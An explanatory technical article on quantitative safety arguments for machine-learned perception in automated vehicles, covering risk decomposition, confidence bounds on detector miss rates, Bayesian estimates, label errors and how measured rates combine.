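Engineers test a detector frame by frame, but the hazard comes from a sequence of errors. ISCaP's last strategy therefore uses a linking expression, a formula that bounds the probability of the sequence using the error rate per frame. In the left-turn example, suppose the vehicle turns too soon only if the detector misses the oncoming car in all of the last five frames. If the detector misses the car at random in 10% of frames when it rains, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁵. In dry weather, with misses in 2% of frames, it is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. If it rains during a tenth of the turns, the weighted average is just over 10⁻⁶, and rain accounts for 99.7% of it.

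As in the earlier stop-sign example, this calculation is correct only if the misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable for rain but not for a car whose surface reflects badly, because the same problem recurs in every frame. Without independence, engineers can be certain only that five misses in a row are no more common than one. The bound is then 0.1, 10,000 times higher than with independent misses. Engineers may therefore need a different linking expression for each condition, and they have to justify each one.

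Unusual cars can dominate the misperception rate without showing up in the tests. Suppose one oncoming car in 1,000 has a badly reflecting surface, and one in ten of those cars goes undetected in every frame. They add 10⁻⁴ to the misperception rate, a hundred times the previous total. If nobody has named such surfaces as a condition, these cars are counted in the nominal case, where they raise the measured miss rate only from 2% to about 2.01%, so the calculated result would barely change. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the nominal case can conceal such exceptions and propose dividing it further. They also concede that their case study, which uses the lidar detector PointPillars, makes an independence assumption that does not suit unusual cars.

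The claims at the bottom of the tree, G-fMPi,j,k-MR, cover only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern. If the pattern concerns cars within 20 metres, a miss at 80 metres does not count against the detector, although it would lower an ordinary accuracy score. The same error has a separate limit in each scenario and condition. The paper's formula for the metric in these claims counts the frames without the error, but its case study uses the share of frames with the error, as the template requires.

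### Deductive steps and inductive leaves

A step in an argument is deductive if the lower claims, when true, guarantee the upper one, and inductive if they only make it likely. ISCaP is meant to use deductive steps throughout the argument except at the leaves, where evidence directly supports a claim. Test results can support a leaf only inductively, because future images may differ from the tested ones.

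They took this division from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, who defends it for safety cases in general. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), he gives two reasons. First, a reviewer can check a deductive step without reading the rest of the case, whereas a gap in an inductive step either does not matter or must be compensated for elsewhere in the case. Second, no one can estimate the size of the gap. Engineers who know which missing claim would close it should have added that claim, and engineers who do not know the claim cannot tell how much it matters. The pedestrian tree in the first section had a gap of this kind, which a claim limiting position errors would close.

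Rushby would accept a leaf claim, one that is not broken down further, once the evidence for it passes a threshold, which reviewers may set informally. The evidence should be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. In an example with invented probabilities, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one still passes 33% of the time, partly because the standard for judging the results may be wrong. Requiring high confidence that the specification is testable cuts the 33% to 13%. A detector's results are judged against the labels on the test images, so wrong labels would weaken a leaf claim in the same way.

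One objection to strictly deductive steps is that they are hard to write. Rushby replies that the difficulty may be real and that an inductive shortcut would only seem to remove it, though he suspects that deduction suits claims about software correctness better than claims about safety. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, tolerates inductive steps early in a project. It suggests attaching an unsupported "something missing here" claim to each one so that the gap stays visible.

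ISCaP only partly achieves this. The chain rule and the law of total probability are theorems, but the independence of successive errors is an empirical assumption. The template puts the linking expression in a context node, and GSN does not require evidence for a context. A team could therefore complete every goal in the tree without justifying the independence assumption, which changed the left-turn result by a factor of 10,000. Making that assumption a goal with its own evidence would fix this.

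### The remainder

Two goals in the tree are about completeness. One of them, G-MPi-N, is the claim that no misperception outside the listed pattern can cause a crash in the scenario. Engineers can support it with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, or by simulating the scenario many times and checking that every crash contains one of the listed sequences. If the claim is false, the overlooked crashes belong in the remainder, γres. But the evidence for γres concerns missing scenarios, so it would not cover misperceptions overlooked within a known scenario.

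For missing scenarios, Salay and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-crash situations from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The list accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and the other 0.6% could serve as a basis for γres. They note that this assumes crashes caused by people are a guide to those caused by automated vehicles, and that the figure covers only reported crashes.

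The 0.6% is a share, so it must be multiplied by a crash rate before it can be added to the sum. If human drivers have one severe accident in 100,000 hours, and the same share applies to severe accidents, the unlisted types contribute 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That would use up 60% of a vehicle's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, leaving 40% for the listed types. The unlisted types also matter more as the vehicle improves. If an ADS prevented 99% of the listed types of crash and none of the others, the unlisted types would make up 38% of its crashes.

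Human crash data may give a figure that is too high or too low. Many of the crashes in the 0.6% may have nothing to do with perception, which would make the figure too high. A detector can also make errors that people rarely make, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. The resulting rear-end collision is on the list, but its frequency among human drivers is weak evidence of how often the detector would cause it. The paper's case study leaves γres unknown, so the total for the component is incomplete.

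### The limits as a risk budget

Because the limits add up, a team can divide γC among scenarios. If left turns may cause at most 10⁻⁷ crashes per hour, the example's rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which excludes the badly reflecting cars, is five times too high. The team could improve the detector in rain or have the vehicle wait for larger gaps in traffic, which should lower the share of misperceptions that end in a crash. If the vehicle instead avoided left turns in the rain, it would give up a tenth of its left turns and the rate would drop to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. However, crashes involving the badly reflecting cars would still occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 500 times the limit.

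The structure also reduces the work needed after retraining. Only the frame-level claims need new results, from which the team can recalculate the higher-level limits. Exposure usually stays the same, unless the vehicle's driving rules account for the detector's weaknesses, as in the example of avoiding turns in the rain.

ISCaP treats every crash as equally severe. Salay and colleagues propose parallel copies of the tree to distinguish degrees of injury, since fewer missed frames may cause a crash when the oncoming car is faster. The template also counts exposure only in occurrences, so it does not yet cover a continuous task such as following a lorry, for which BMW uses a share of driving time.

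### Hazards that the vehicle overlooks

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City, University of London and Intel, starts with hazards on the road instead of the detector. In its model, a vehicle moves between six states: normal driving, a hazard it perceives, a hazard it overlooks, a hazard it notices late, a false alarm, and an accident. The hazard rate comes from drone recordings of German motorways. The paper counts a hazard whenever two vehicles would collide within five seconds if the one in front braked and the one behind accelerated. This happened about 197 times per hour, or once every 18 seconds.

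At that rate, a vehicle meets 1.8 million hazards in 9,100 hours of driving. If the perception system overlooks one in 10,000, it overlooks 180. With the accident probabilities that the researchers chose, roughly one overlooked hazard in 9,000 ends in an accident, so the modelled probability of an accident in those 9,100 hours is almost 2%. If the system overlooks five hazards in 10,000, the probability rises to about 8%. Like ISCaP, the calculation multiplies exposure by misperception rate and crash rate.

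The model also includes accidents that happen after correct perception, which ISCaP's A-Sys assumption leaves out. If one correctly perceived hazard in a million still ends in an accident because the vehicle responds badly, about 1.8 accidents are expected, since nearly all of the 1.8 million hazards are correctly perceived. The probability of at least one accident then exceeds 80%, and a perfect detector would hardly make the vehicle safer. The one-in-a-million figure is an input to a sensitivity analysis, not a measurement, but the result shows why a limit on perception errors cannot replace a limit on the vehicle's crashes.

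Popov and colleagues' model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of ending in an accident, however long it goes unnoticed. Their finding that this duration has a negligible effect on safety should be interpreted with care, because the model could hardly produce any other result. In ISCaP, by contrast, five missed frames can cause a crash where four do not.

### Dividing the limit among components

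*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) divides a limit on pedestrian collisions among sensing, planning and acting. In the paper's example, an impact below 10 km/h is allowed at most once in 100,000 hours, and a vehicle driving at 50 km/h on urban roads meets a pedestrian on the road once in 1,000 hours. The permitted probability of such an impact is therefore 1% per encounter.

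The engineers then write down what each component must do. For example, sensing must place a pedestrian within a stated error once the pedestrian is in range, and the brakes must deliver roughly the deceleration that planning requests. A computer-checked proof would show that no collision can happen while all these conditions hold. A collision then requires at least one violation, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities of the separate violations. The engineers can therefore divide the 1% among the three components however they like, without assuming that failures are independent.

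Such a proof would play the same role as ISCaP's G-MPi-N for a formal model of the vehicle. It depends on assumptions about the environment, such as a maximum speed for pedestrians, which the example does not verify. It also does not cover what happens after a violation. Since a violation could lead to an impact above 40 km/h, the strictest limit applies, which is at most one such impact in a billion hours. This reduces the permitted probability from 1% to one in a million.

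A more recent method also covers the individual sensors. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from an accident limit of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It multiplies the probability of a perception error by the probabilities that the error matters in the situation, that nobody can prevent the collision, and that harm follows. It then treats objects detected in the wrong place differently from missed objects.

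The researchers use a collision-severity model for objects detected in the wrong place. In the model, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h follows another at 80 km/h, at a measured distance of 109.4 metres, the minimum safe distance. If the car in front is closer than measured, the vehicle may hit it. The researchers accept a speed difference of up to 50 km/h at impact, which allows a position error of up to 17 metres. Because this requirement has no probability attached, the risk sum leaves out collisions with a speed difference below 50 km/h, although they can injure people.

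For missed objects, a Bayesian model sets a separate limit for each band of distance, since missing a nearby car is more likely to cause a hazard. The permitted rate rises from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour within 25 metres to 1.6 × 10⁻³ per hour between 175 and 200 metres. The bands suit the way sensors perform, and developers can test each one separately.

Yu and colleagues use the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to split a limit between camera and lidar. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds to every possible combination of the others. Here the contributors are error rates and accuracies of the two detectors, and the joint result is the miss rate of a tracking program that combines the detectors' outputs. The researchers varied the inputs, fitted a weighted linear model to the tracker's output and read the Shapley values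 from the model's coefficients. The lidar's miss rate had almost eight times as much influence as the camera's. For a limit of 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, the method allows the lidar detector to miss 3.49% of objects and the camera detector 9.67%.

The values indicate where an improvement would help most, but the experiment does not support the allocation. The researchers report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that it meets the requirement, although it is 24 times the limit. Their own counts, 89 missed frames in 1,000 runs of 5,793 frames, give 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still above the limit. The limit is also per hour, whereas the result is per frame. At ten frames per second, 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per frame is about one missed frame every two hours. In Rushby's terms, the step from sensors to tracker is inductive. It depends on a straight line fitted to changes of one percentage point, which cannot predict a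 miss rate to within a few millionths.

### When one network does everything

All of these methods need a perception output that engineers can compare with the true scene. An end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands, may not produce such an output. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of these models, finds that the public evidence for their safety is still mostly benchmark performance.

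*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a GSN safety case for SimLingo running in the CARLA driving simulator. SimLingo is an end-to-end vision-language-action (VLA) model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces driving actions and a commentary. The hazard analysis lists five functions, including handling camera information properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. One argument pattern contains the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, such as an order to reverse towards a pedestrian, and another contains the claim that it accepts safe ones. ISCaP has no place for the hazard of obeying a dangerous instruction, because the network could detect the pedestrian correctly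 and still obey.

The SimLingo case keeps the split by situation but contains no rates. In principle, engineers could add them. What is left of ISCaP's formula is

```
P(crash) = P(crash outside every scenario)
           + Σi P(HBSSi) × Σj P(POi,j | HBSSi) × P(crash | HBSSi, POi,j)
```

Exposure and the share of each condition remain as factors. The last factor now combines the misperception rate, the linking expression and the crash rate, so engineers must measure it by running the whole system. They no longer need to assume that errors are independent or that the list of misperceptions is complete, but they need far more tests. In the left-turn example, a few hundred images are enough to estimate that a detector misses 10% of frames in the rain. The crash rate in the rain is one in 200,000 turns, so the team would have to simulate many times 200,000 turns and repeat them after each retraining.

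*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the British company Wayve, divides the safety case along the development process into requirements, testing and monitoring after release. Each part is divided into stages, and each stage into factors such as staff, tools, methods and data. This works for any architecture and can reveal a missing review or an unsuitable data set, but it doesn't produce a rate of harm. The top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, becomes a claim that it meets all its requirements, with a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. For a quantitative case, someone would still have to derive the permitted rates.

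Some end-to-end models do provide intermediate results. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the model TransFuser++ passes its obstacle detections and lane estimates to a separate safety layer. Engineers could test those detections like an ordinary detector's, but ISCaP's completeness claim would be hard to defend. The network may steer using information missing from its reported detections, so it could turn too soon even when it reports the oncoming car correctly.

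A separate guard on the network's commands offers a better starting point. The one in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) limits throttle, brake and steering using rules derived from established safety and vehicle-dynamics models. In a set of rare situations, it reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% without retraining. Engineers can prove properties of such rules, and a crash that the rules should prevent requires both a dangerous command and a failure of the guard. However, the guard relies on scene information from the same network, so if the network misses an oncoming car, the guard may miss it too.

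## What can test data show about a single claim?

Suppose a leaf claim is that a detector misses the car ahead in at most 12% of frames when the scene is crowded. Salay and colleagues tested the PointPillars detector on 67 lidar frames of crowded scenes, and it missed the car in 3 of them. The observed rate, 3/67 or 4.5%, is well under the limit, but the detector might have missed the car in none of another 67 frames, or in seven. The argument therefore needs an upper confidence bound, which is calculated to lie above the true rate in a stated share of repeated tests, such as 95% or 99%.

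### From a count to a bound

Salay and colleagues use the normal approximation, which assumes that observed rates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve:

```
bound = m + z × √( m × (1 − m) / n )

m = observed share of frames with a miss (3/67 = 0.045)
n = number of frames (67)
z = 2.58 for a two-sided 99% interval
```

The result is 0.045 + 0.065 = 0.110, so the 12% claim appears to hold. They consider the approximation acceptable for more than 30 frames, but its accuracy also depends on the number of misses, and with only three misses the scatter is lopsided. With no misses, the formula gives a bound of zero, even if only a handful of frames were tested.

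The exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of misses in n independent trials. The bound is the miss rate p at which a result as good as the observed one would be just 0.5% likely:

```
Σ (k = 0 to 3)  C(67, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(67 − k) = 0.005

C(67, k) = number of ways to choose k frames out of 67
```

The solution is about 0.154, so the data do not support the 12% claim. The approximate bound of 0.110 was far too low. If the true miss rate were 0.110, 5.4% of such tests would produce three or fewer misses, about eleven times the 0.5% that the 99% interval allows.

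The equation uses 0.5% because a two-sided 99% interval leaves that much in each tail. A safety claim needs only the upper limit, so a team could instead use a one-sided 99% bound, which is 0.142 here, as long as it chooses this before seeing the results.

Small differences at a leaf can grow further up the tree. In the previous section's left-turn example, five misses in a row make the vehicle turn too soon. If the misses are independent, a run of five is more than five times as likely at a miss rate of 0.154 as at 0.110.

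When a test produces no failures, the exact calculation is simple. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, if a detector finds the car in all of 300 frames, its miss rate is at most about 1% with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

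This rule also shows how much testing a strict claim needs. In BMW's example of a car partly blocking the lane, the ADS is allowed to fail to react in at most one encounter in two million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 6 million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. One failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 9.5 million encounters.

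Engineers model failures per hour with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events in a period when events occur independently at a constant rate. With no failures in T hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. One failure raises it to about 4.7/T, and two raise it to about 6.3/T.

### Bayesian estimates

Werling and colleagues use a different figure in their calculations. They start with a prior, a distribution that describes what engineers believe about the failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. Their prior treats all values as equally likely, and the mean of the updated distribution is

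```
failure probability per trial = (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)
failure rate per hour         = (failures + 1) / hours
```

Three misses in 67 frames give an estimated miss rate of 4/69, or 5.8%. In one of the paper's examples, engineers re-enact an encounter 1,000 times on a test track, and three sensor channels fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Their estimated failure rates are about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, which the paper misprints as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000. In another example, a lane-keeping component completes 2,000 hours without a failure, which gives an estimated rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour.

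The posterior mean is the probability that the next trial fails, given the prior and the data, so it suits a calculation of expected harm. It is not an upper bound on the failure rate. After 2,000 hours without a failure, the same Bayesian calculation gives a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and a 37% chance that the true rate is higher. The 95% upper bound is 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour, three times the mean.

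The mean can also mislead when the same failure probability enters a formula several times. For the detector with 3 misses in 67 frames, the fifth power of the mean is 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging the fifth power over the whole updated distribution gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost six times as much, because the higher possible miss rates make five misses in a row much more likely. The second estimate is better because it accounts for uncertainty about the true rate.

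Researchers disagree about whether the flat prior is cautious. Werling and colleagues call it generally conservative, since its mean is a failure probability of one half. Zhao and colleagues warn that such priors can be dangerously optimistic when a test produces few or no failures. Both have a point, because the flat prior puts 90% of its weight on failure probabilities above 10%, which a few dozen successful trials rule out. It puts hardly any weight on probabilities slightly above a strict limit, which are the hardest to rule out.

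Zhao and colleagues recommend conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the prior beliefs they can justify and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. For example, if the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials and the system completes 3,000 test trials without a failure, a flat prior gives 95% confidence that the system meets the limit. If the engineers can justify only 10% prior confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, the worst-case prior places all their remaining belief just above the one-in-1,000 limit, and the same test gives only 62% confidence.

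### Which errors to count

Ordinary accuracy scores count harmless errors as well as dangerous ones, so a less safe detector can score higher. Suppose a test set contains 200 nearby cars and 800 distant ones, and only missing a nearby car is dangerous. Detector A misses 2 nearby and 70 distant cars, while detector B misses 12 nearby and 20 distant ones. B has the lower overall miss rate, 3.2% against 7.2%, but it misses 6% of the nearby cars, compared with 1% for A.

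ISCaP's frame-level claims therefore use what Salay and colleagues call a risk-aware metric:

```
m = (test frames with the dangerous error) / (all test frames)
```

The test frames must come from the scenario and condition named in the claim. The paper's printed formula counts the frames without the error, so for the 67 crowded frames it would give 64/67, or 95.5%. This is a success rate and cannot be used as an estimate of the failure rate.

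Counting only nearby cars also leaves less data. Detector A missed 2 of 200 nearby cars, or 1%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 3.1%. If it had missed 20 of 2,000, the bound would be about 1.5%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a detection. Developers usually take the area where the detector's box and the labelled box overlap and divide it by the total area the two boxes cover. A poorly placed box may count as a success if they accept a value of 0.5 but not if they require 0.7. For a safety claim, this threshold should follow from the position error that the vehicle can tolerate, because a lenient threshold would hide dangerous errors.

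### What other evidence contributes

Evidence about a learned component falls into four categories, and only some of it provides numbers for the risk calculation:

| Evidence | Example | Role in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rates | Missed cars in labelled recordings | Enter the sum as upper bounds |
| Tests for specific weaknesses | Misses in images with added blur or rain | Enter the sum only if the condition's frequency is known |
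| Design-time controls | Checks that the training data include enough cyclists | Support trust in the measured rate |
| Operation-time controls | A monitor that flags doubtful outputs | The share of errors caught can enter the sum if tests can measure it |

A test with artificial blur may show that the miss rate rises from 2% to 30%. If camera images are that blurred in 0.1% of driving time, the blur adds about 0.03 percentage points to the average miss rate. Without that exposure figure, the test reveals a weakness but can't be used to estimate its effect on the average. The figure is often missing for adversarial examples, images that someone has altered slightly to make the network fail, because nobody knows how often they will occur on the road.

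Passing such tests does not guarantee a lower failure rate in normal use. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained the sign detector of a small ground robot to resist such alterations. The detector's average precision, a common accuracy score, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such training can make a component less reliable overall.

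Design-time controls have no separate term because the measured rate already includes their effect. If developers discover that the detector often overlooks cyclists and add more cyclists to the training data, the improvement should appear in the next test. Subtracting a further amount for better training data would count the improvement twice. The discovery may still reveal a condition that needs its own leaf claim.

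A monitor acts after the detector has made an error. To measure the share of errors it catches, engineers need to test it on errors the detector actually makes. They also need a claim about false alarms, because a monitor that flagged every image would catch every error but prevent the vehicle from ever driving.

### Test data that do not match the road

A bound applies only to the mix of situations that the test set represents. The detector in the first section has error rates of 0.1% in dry weather and 2% in rain, so it averages 0.48% on a road where it rains a fifth of the time. A test set with equal numbers of dry and rainy images would give 1.05%. Developers often balance their data this way so that the network learns every condition well. They can still use a balanced test set if they measure the error rate in each condition separately and weight the results by how often each condition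 occurs on the road.

The weights come from an operational profile, a description of how likely each input is in use. Dong and colleagues apply the idea on a very fine scale. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

```
λ = Σi Opi × λi

λ   = probability that the network misclassifies the next input
Opi = probability that the next input falls in cell i
λi  = probability of a misclassification within cell i
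```

In their simplest example, the inputs are points in a square that belong to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points from different classes are 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divide the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004 and assume that each cell contains only one class. They test random points in each cell and estimate the profile from the density of the collected data. The plain average failure rate is 0.30%. The weighted rate is higher, at 0.49%, because most errors occur near the border between the classes, where inputs are also common.

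On the ordinary test set, however, the same network has an error rate of 1.8%, almost four times the weighted estimate of 0.49%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness to small changes in the input. Another possible reason is that most cells contain no labelled data. For these cells, the method treats the network's majority answer as correct, so a cell where the network is always wrong counts as error-free. The researchers acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the network has such failure regions. Their 97.5% upper bound also rounds to 0.49%, so it does not account for the possibility that the assumed labels are wrong. If the test points follow the operational profile, 1.8% is the more direct estimate, and a safety case should not replace it with 0.49%.

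Images have far too many possible values for a complete grid. Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in this smaller space and test a random sample of regions. Estimating the profile does not require labels, so recordings from a vehicle fleet are a practical source. However, the recordings must match future use, and the researchers note that engineers may need expert knowledge or data from similar products to correct them.

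Dividing the data by a few named conditions is coarser but easier to check. *CODEI* calculates intervals for miss and false-alarm rates that depend on factors such as object size, colour and weather, and *CODEI* (2025) uses the upper ends for a worst-case analysis. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images, and split the results on its standard validation images by weather and time of day. The results for people were:

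| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8–45% |

The estimates follow the Bayesian formula above, so the fog estimate is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2). The intervals are binomial intervals calculated from the counts. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the people appear in fog at dawn or dusk, so the overall figure would hardly change if the detector missed all of them. Herd and colleagues treat this situation as a gap in the data that calls for more testing or a restriction on driving. The fog interval supports a stronger conclusion, since even its upper end is well below the overall rate. However, if the 22 people appeared in only a few images, the interval should be wider.

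The study represents each result in Subjective Logic, a calculus that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The uncertainty is 2/(trials + 2), which is 0.083 for the foggy images and 0.00008 for all images pooled. When the researchers combine the situations, weighted by how often each occurs, the detection rate stays at 65.3% but the uncertainty is 21 times the pooled value, as if they had tested about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. This increase may partly reflect how finely the researchers split the data, as well as how many situations lack data. Each situation starts with its own prior, so averaging the uncertainties of k situations in proportion to their data gives about k times the pooled uncertainty.

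Herd and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true values. This confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that failure rates on the road are constant within each situation. At night, for example, people in dark clothing may be much harder to detect than the average person.

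The sensitivity tests show that some estimates depend on more than the data. Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimated detection rate in fog from 21.7% to 28.3%, but changed the rate on clear days by only 0.04 percentage points. Mislabelling some clear-day results as fog also raised the estimated detection rate in fog. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, so the Bayesian estimate of a 33% detection rate in these conditions comes entirely from the prior.

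Finer splits make such cases more common. Ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have no test data. The figures in the table also include people who are far away or mostly hidden, so a safety case would need to count the dangerous misses separately.

### Frames that are not separate trials

All the bounds so far assume independent trials, but successive video frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose a detector never misses in 200 recordings of different cars, each with 50 frames. Counting all 10,000 frames as trials gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. But if the detector either finds a given car in every frame or misses it in every frame, there are only 200 independent trials and the bound is 1.5%, fifty times higher.

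Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same recording. With 50 frames per recording and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames count as about 392 independent ones, and the bound is 0.77%. The correlation can't be estimated from a test without misses, so the cautious choice is to count each recording as one observation.

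Zhao and colleagues mention a belief that dependence between successive demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, but they want it studied further. The example above is a reason not to rely on that belief for video. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) calls correlation in the observations the key technical concern in defining a robot's detection probability.

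Even separate recordings may not be independent. A hundred cars filmed on one street on one afternoon share the same light and camera. Recording on many roads and days would therefore support a general claim better than recording for longer in the same place.

### Wrong labels and use outside the tested scope

If a person labelling images overlooks a stop sign behind a branch and the detector overlooks it too, the test records no error. Such shared mistakes are likely, because signs that are hard for people to see are often hard for detectors as well. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) adds terms to the calculation for wrong labels, use outside the tested scope, and monitors.

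Their example is a stop-sign detector that may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, with 99.99% confidence. In a perfect test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. The observed rate therefore has to be about a quarter below the limit. With all the terms included, the requirement is

```
(t + l) × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g) ≤ 0.002

t = upper bound on the miss rate in the test
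l = share of images with a wrong label
o = share of use outside the tested scope
d = share of misses that a monitor catches (lower bound)
g = share of out-of-scope use that the vehicle recognises
```

The detector in the example is intended for public roads in Germany, but a driver may cross into France, or sign designs may change. Nobody can test every such case, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the detector always fails outside its scope. They set the share of out-of-scope use at 0.05%, based on fleet data and expert judgement. Journeys abroad make up half of this use, and satellite positioning recognises 99% of them, so g, the share of out-of-scope use that is recognised, is 49.5%. In a test, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, which gives a lower bound of 30% on the share of misses it catches.

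The highest permitted value of t depends on which terms the argument includes:

| Terms included | With correct labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope added | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Monitor for misses added | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Position check added | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and the other terms are left out, the detector must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. The calculation counts every wrong label as a hidden miss, which is pessimistic but avoids assuming that wrong labels are spread evenly over easy and hard images.

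The same approach becomes impractical for stricter claims. If a component may fail in only one case in two million, a label error rate of 0.1% is 2,000 times the limit, even if the test shows no failures. Developers would need much better labels or a less pessimistic argument about which label errors matter. Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating label errors from disagreements between several people who label the same images. This will miss some errors, because two people can overlook the same half-hidden sign. Reviewing only the images where the detector disagrees with the label will likewise miss errors that the detector and the label share.

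More testing on German roads cannot reduce the term for use outside the scope either. If that term exceeded 0.2%, even a perfect detector would not meet the claim unless the vehicle recognised some of this use. Kläs and colleagues recommend detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs but consider it questionable to include their success rate in the calculation. Developers can measure such a detector's false alarms on familiar data, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs. Checking the vehicle's position avoids this problem because the border is known.

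### Tuning on the test set and retraining

Developers can also weaken a test by using its results to choose between versions. If a team trains 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests them all on 200 images, the best version will typically miss only about five objects, or 2.5%, through luck. The one-sided 95% upper bound would fall below the true rate in 2.6% of tests of a single version, but in 41% of cases for the best of the 20 if their errors are unrelated. Versions of the same network often make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

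To prevent this, Werling and colleagues recommend keeping the validation data separate from the development data and restricting the developers' access to them. Each recording must also belong entirely to one set or the other. If a team puts alternate frames of one drive into the training and test sets, the network will be tested on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on.

Retraining raises a similar problem because the earlier results belong to a different network. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual statistical model assumes a fixed system in an unchanging environment. If a component runs without a failure for 2,000 hours before retraining and 500 hours afterwards, combining the two periods gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour. The 500 hours on the new version alone give a bound of 6 × 10⁻³, five times higher. CUBICS currently gives old and new observations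 equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce overconfident estimates when performance changes.

If the new version is similar, a team could use the earlier results to justify a cautious prior. The team can also run the new version on the same test images, because the scenarios and conditions in the claims have not changed. But if developers see the results each time and adjust the network to them, the test set gradually becomes part of the development data, and the team will need new images.

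## How are the measured rates combined into one figure?

A vehicle can fail to brake for an object only if there is an object in its path. The simplest calculation therefore has two factors, the rate at which the vehicle meets such objects (the trigger) and the probability that it detects one too late:

```
rate of hazardous behaviour = trigger rate × P(failure | trigger)
```

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) multiply these rates for automated braking. If a vehicle meets at most 0.01 objects per km and misses at most one in 1,000 of them, it causes at most 10⁻⁵ collisions per km, or one per 100,000 km. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 has adopted the method in an annex.

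Each of the two factors has its own upper confidence bound. If the first bound is wrong with probability at most α₁ and the second with probability at most α₂, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most α₁ + α₂. The combined confidence is therefore at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂), so two 97.5% bounds give at least 95%. If the two data sets are independent, the confidence levels multiply, but this raises the combined confidence only to 95.06%.

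Splitting the claim can greatly reduce the driving required. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁵ collisions per km directly, with 95% confidence, takes 300,000 km without a collision. Suppose a vehicle records 80 objects in 10,000 km. The 97.5% upper bound on the trigger rate is then just under 0.01 per km, and the team needs about 3,700 encounters without a miss to bound the other factor, the probability of a miss per encounter. It can stage these encounters on a test track or take them from existing recordings. Collecting them on the road would take about 460,000 km of driving, more than the direct test.

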